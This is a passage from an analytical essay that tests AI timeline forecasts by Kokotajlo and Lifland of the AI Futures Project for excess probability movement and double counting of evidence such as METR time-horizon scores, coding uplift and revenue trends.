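| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | – |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The April 2026 dates for TED-AI are the January dates minus a year and a half, because the project's text gives only the size of the change. A smaller problem is that Kokotajlo's entry for April 2025 is based on a statement about an "intelligence explosion", although in February he had also given 2028 for AGI itself.

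The project traces Kokotajlo's views back to 2018, when he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. In early 2020 he raised this to 40%. Both forecasts have the same event and deadline, so they form a belief stream, with an excess movement of 0.04. In November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030, and the project plots this as an AGI median of 2030. A critic should not add the November forecast to the stream, because humanity might pass that point before or after machines match human intelligence.

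### One milestone and one deadline

TED-AI is the only milestone in the table whose forecasts cover both the delays of 2025 and the return in 2026. The calculation below follows, from the publication of *AI 2027* to April 2026, Kokotajlo's probability that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2029. It stops in April because the forecasters changed the question in August, when they decided to assume from then on that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they hadn't previously thought much about whether to allow for government intervention, and some had assumed there would be none.

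Only the August 2025 forecast needs no interpolation, since a median at the end of 2029 means a 50% chance by then. If the median is later than the deadline, the calculation spreads half of the probability evenly between the forecast date and the median. The one number Kokotajlo published that can check this rule is his December 2025 estimate of a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, for which the rule gives 10%. If the median is earlier than the deadline, the calculation adds ten percentage points for each year between them, which is a guess. A median given only as a year counts as the middle of that year, as in the project's own practice.

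| Forecast | Probability of TED-AI by the end of 2029 | Movement | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 65% (interpolated) | – | – |
| August 2025 | 50% | 0.0225 | +0.045 |
| November 2025 | 45% (interpolated) | 0.0025 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 40% (interpolated) | 0.0025 | −0.005 |
| April 2026 | 55% (interpolated) | 0.0225 | +0.030 |

Total movement is 0.05. Uncertainty rose from 0.2275 to 0.2475, so uncertainty reduction is −0.02. Subtracting that from total movement gives an excess of 0.07. If the guess of ten points a year should have been five or fifteen, the excess is 0.03 or 0.13. The running total of movement plus current uncertainty is now 1.3 times its starting value. Up to 76% of rational forecasters could reach that ratio at some point.

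Lifland's medians also moved later during 2025 and earlier in April 2026, but his excess movement is negative, at −0.03. By the same rule, his medians give probabilities of about 38%, 28%, 21%, 22% and 26% for the same event. When Kokotajlo became less confident that TED-AI would arrive by 2029, his forecast fell towards 50%. Lifland was already below 50%, so becoming less confident moved his forecast further from 50%.

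The choice of deadline matters just as much for Kokotajlo alone. If the critic had chosen the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's stream would be about 42%, 27%, 23%, 20% and 27%, and his excess would be −0.02 by April 2026. The November update gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, a range that covers all its authors' forecasts. Adding it would bring Kokotajlo's excess to between 0.02 and 0.16, although some of that rise could come from the new assumption about the pace of development.

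The Automated Coder record needs less guesswork. Kokotajlo's median of late 2029 means a probability of about 50% by the end of that year. In August he gave a 50% chance by November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, which implies about 85% by the end of 2029. His April figure was between the two. Wherever it fell, the excess is between −0.06 and zero, because a step that starts at 50% adds nothing. In August Kokotajlo also put the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%, so November's revision adds no excess there either.

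A critic who distrusts this interpolation can use a cruder limit. The project's records show that Kokotajlo restated his dates eight times after January 2025. Even if his probability had moved by 30 points each time, total movement would be 8 × 0.09 = 0.72. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the lowest cutoff is 1.31, and the lowest that Augenblick and Rabin have proved is 2.07. His dates have therefore not moved enough to reject the hypothesis that he is rational. But 0.72 would still be nearly three times the expected movement from 50%, and his real total could easily include a few cases of repeated counting. The critic has to look for those in Kokotajlo's reasons.

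### The reasons for moving later, then sooner

Much of the delay in 2025 came from revisions to the model. The AI Futures Project's December model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous one, and the project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. For example, the old model didn't account for software research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. Kokotajlo wrote that he still intuitively expected an Automated Coder within five years, but that he was mostly following the model. When he moved his forecast to an earlier date in April, he was partly returning to that intuition.

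The April revision relied heavily on METR, an organisation that measures how long a programming task an AI model can complete. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. The project gave these reasons:

| Reason for the April revision | Origin | What it changed |
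|---|---|---|
| A new version of METR's measurements | METR | The data behind the trend |
| Scores for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | The data behind the trend |
| A faster trend in time horizons | Mostly the two items above | Doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 (4.5 for Lifland) |
| The "impressiveness" of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Time horizon needed for an Automated Coder, from 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo only) |

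The first three rows describe one update, because the new scores are the evidence for the faster trend. A forecaster who shortened his dates for the scores and again for the trend would count the same evidence twice. The project could avoid this by fitting the trend once to all the data, but Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the doubling time themselves, and nobody else can see how much each item influenced their choice.

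Some of the evidence for a faster trend was also old. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated a doubling time of about 135 days (four and a half months) for that year. In December, Kokotajlo mentioned a recent doubling time of about four months, but leaned towards the view that the trend would slow down because companies couldn't keep expanding one kind of training so quickly. The new models kept up the fast pace, which was evidence against a slowdown. But the 2025 scores had already influenced his December forecast. If they helped to persuade him again in April, when the project cited "further analysis" of existing data, he should have asked what the analysis showed that he hadn't already taken into account.

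### Using Claude Opus 4.6 twice

Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast both as a data point in METR's trend and as his reason for lowering the requirement. Using the model in both ways can be correct, because the doubling time is how fast time horizons grow and the requirement is how long they need to become. METR's score is evidence about the doubling time. Experience with the model can be evidence about the requirement, if the model is more useful than its score would suggest. Suppose Kokotajlo had expected a certain kind of programming work to need a time horizon of several weeks, and Opus 4.6 could do it with a horizon of about 12 hours. He would then have a reason to lower the requirement that he could not have gotten from the score alone.

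It would be repeated counting if the model impressed him simply because it could finish long tasks, since METR already measures that. One test is to ask what he would have done if METR had given the same model a horizon of 40 hours. Its usefulness would then have been less surprising, so he should have lowered the requirement by less. If he would have lowered it by more, he was counting the score again. In the update, he says only that he was impressed, which fits either explanation.

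The score was very uncertain because Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted METR's set of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure was near 66 hours, Opus 4.6 was useful because its time horizon was long, so its usefulness was not a good reason to lower the requirement. Once METR measured the longer horizon, the same ability would move Kokotajlo's dates earlier a second time.

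In a simple extrapolation, if the best model has an 80% time horizon of one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a horizon of three years takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 6 months. So even if the lower requirement were entirely a mistake, it would account for only about a quarter of the total change. The project's model is more complicated because it lets AI speed up AI research, but Lifland's revision also suggests that the lower requirement was not decisive. The update doesn't mention any such change for him, yet his median for an Automated Coder moved about as far as Kokotajlo's.

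Another passage in the December post is more suspicious. Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information, that he would update again in one to three months when he knew more, and that he expected to move towards "somewhat shorter timelines". If he meant that his average future probability of early AI was higher than his current one, he was violating the martingale property and should have updated at once. But he may have meant only that shorter dates were more likely, with a small chance of a large move the other way. He was also talking about dates, and a forecaster can expect his median date to move in a particular direction without making a mistake.

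### Other forecasters who turned around

Many other forecasters reversed direction at about the same time. A chart from April 2026 tracks forecasters who had given at least two dates for AGI, with some indication of uncertainty and fairly similar definitions. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

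The chart is too rough for calculating excess movement. Its maker treated a "superhuman coder" and the automation of 99% of remote work as similar enough to AGI, and noted that some people had changed their definitions between forecasts. To make the chart readable, the maker also rounded the date when each forecast was made to one of four dates, so a forecast from August 2025 appears under "late 2025". The ranges of uncertainty are partly guesses, because people had published different kinds of interval.

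People with different habits turned in the same direction, which makes a purely personal explanation of Kokotajlo's reversal less likely. They could all have been responding correctly to the same news, or all overreacting to it. They also read one another. The chart's maker took other people's revisions as a hint about which way the maker's own next revision would go, and so as a reason to update immediately. That would count the same evidence twice if the others had moved only because of METR scores the maker had already seen.

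### Uplift and revenue

By August the project had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. It added two more ways to estimate the date. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simple version, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The other method relates the leading AI company's revenue to a general index of AI capability, and extrapolates to the revenue Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder would bring.

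Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and became slightly more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. This makes it less likely that he steered the methods towards one answer, but it doesn't make their evidence independent. All three feed into the same model, with the same assumptions about computing power and research staff. Surveys of Anthropic's employees influenced his figures for uplift, and Anthropic's sales influenced his figure for revenue growth. Uplift and revenue are also linked in the real world, because customers pay for coding tools that speed up their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing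 his inputs.

The model avoids repeated counting by taking a weighted mixture of the three methods' forecasts. A mixture of three identical forecasts is no more certain than any one of them. The risk of repeated counting comes from the extra confidence that Kokotajlo added afterwards. Suppose each method typically misses by 12 months. If their errors are independent, the average of the three typically misses by about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average misses by about 11 months, so agreement between the methods should add very little confidence.

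Kokotajlo also used a fourth method, which compares reality with the events in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to 75%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo called this another interesting convergence, although the comparison relies partly on time horizons, revenue and uplift. He moved his date only one month earlier because of it, so any double counting had little effect.

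Kokotajlo had also considered revenue before August. He gave it some weight in December, when a simple extrapolation pointed to the early 2030s, and the April update cited the rapid growth of Anthropic's sales. Building a formal method from old evidence can reveal that he had misjudged its implications, but sales figures that had already moved his forecast in April should not have moved it again.

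A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should make it less uncertain about when an Automated Coder would arrive. The project replied that its uncertainty should fall in expectation "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise, because the probability would spread over more distant years if progress looked slow. This agrees with the rule for mean dates, in which the expected fall in variance equals the expected squared movement. Lifland's published range did narrow. The middle 80% of his forecast for an Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085 in December 2025, and from June 2027 to October 2070 in August 2026. Some of that change may have come from the decision to assume the fastest feasible pace, which removes futures where governments slow AI down.

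### The November revision

In November, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was making progress. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the pace was roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, and plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and the AI Futures Project estimated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues say the report was the biggest single reason they changed their minds.

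They again present several methods that point to similar dates. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's judgment about research gives July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated give late 2027, and self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. The runs of their own model that match METR's estimate of 1.7 have a median of February 2027. Most of these results depend on what METR or Anthropic found at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

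Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the people who moved their dates earlier after the report were right to, but worries that some moved them too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many of these people were correcting an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

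Kokotajlo had already taken Anthropic's claims into account. In an internal survey in April, its employees had estimated an uplift of about 4, and in August he used 2, partly because he thought they were probably exaggerating. METR's report then gave him an outside assessment of the same company, which was new evidence to the extent that it made the employees' claims more believable. He would have counted the same acceleration twice if he had raised his uplift estimate to match the survey and then shortened his dates again for METR's finding. The forecast for TED-AI before 2028 will resolve by the end of 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. A critic will then be able to add an outcome to at least one of his streams.
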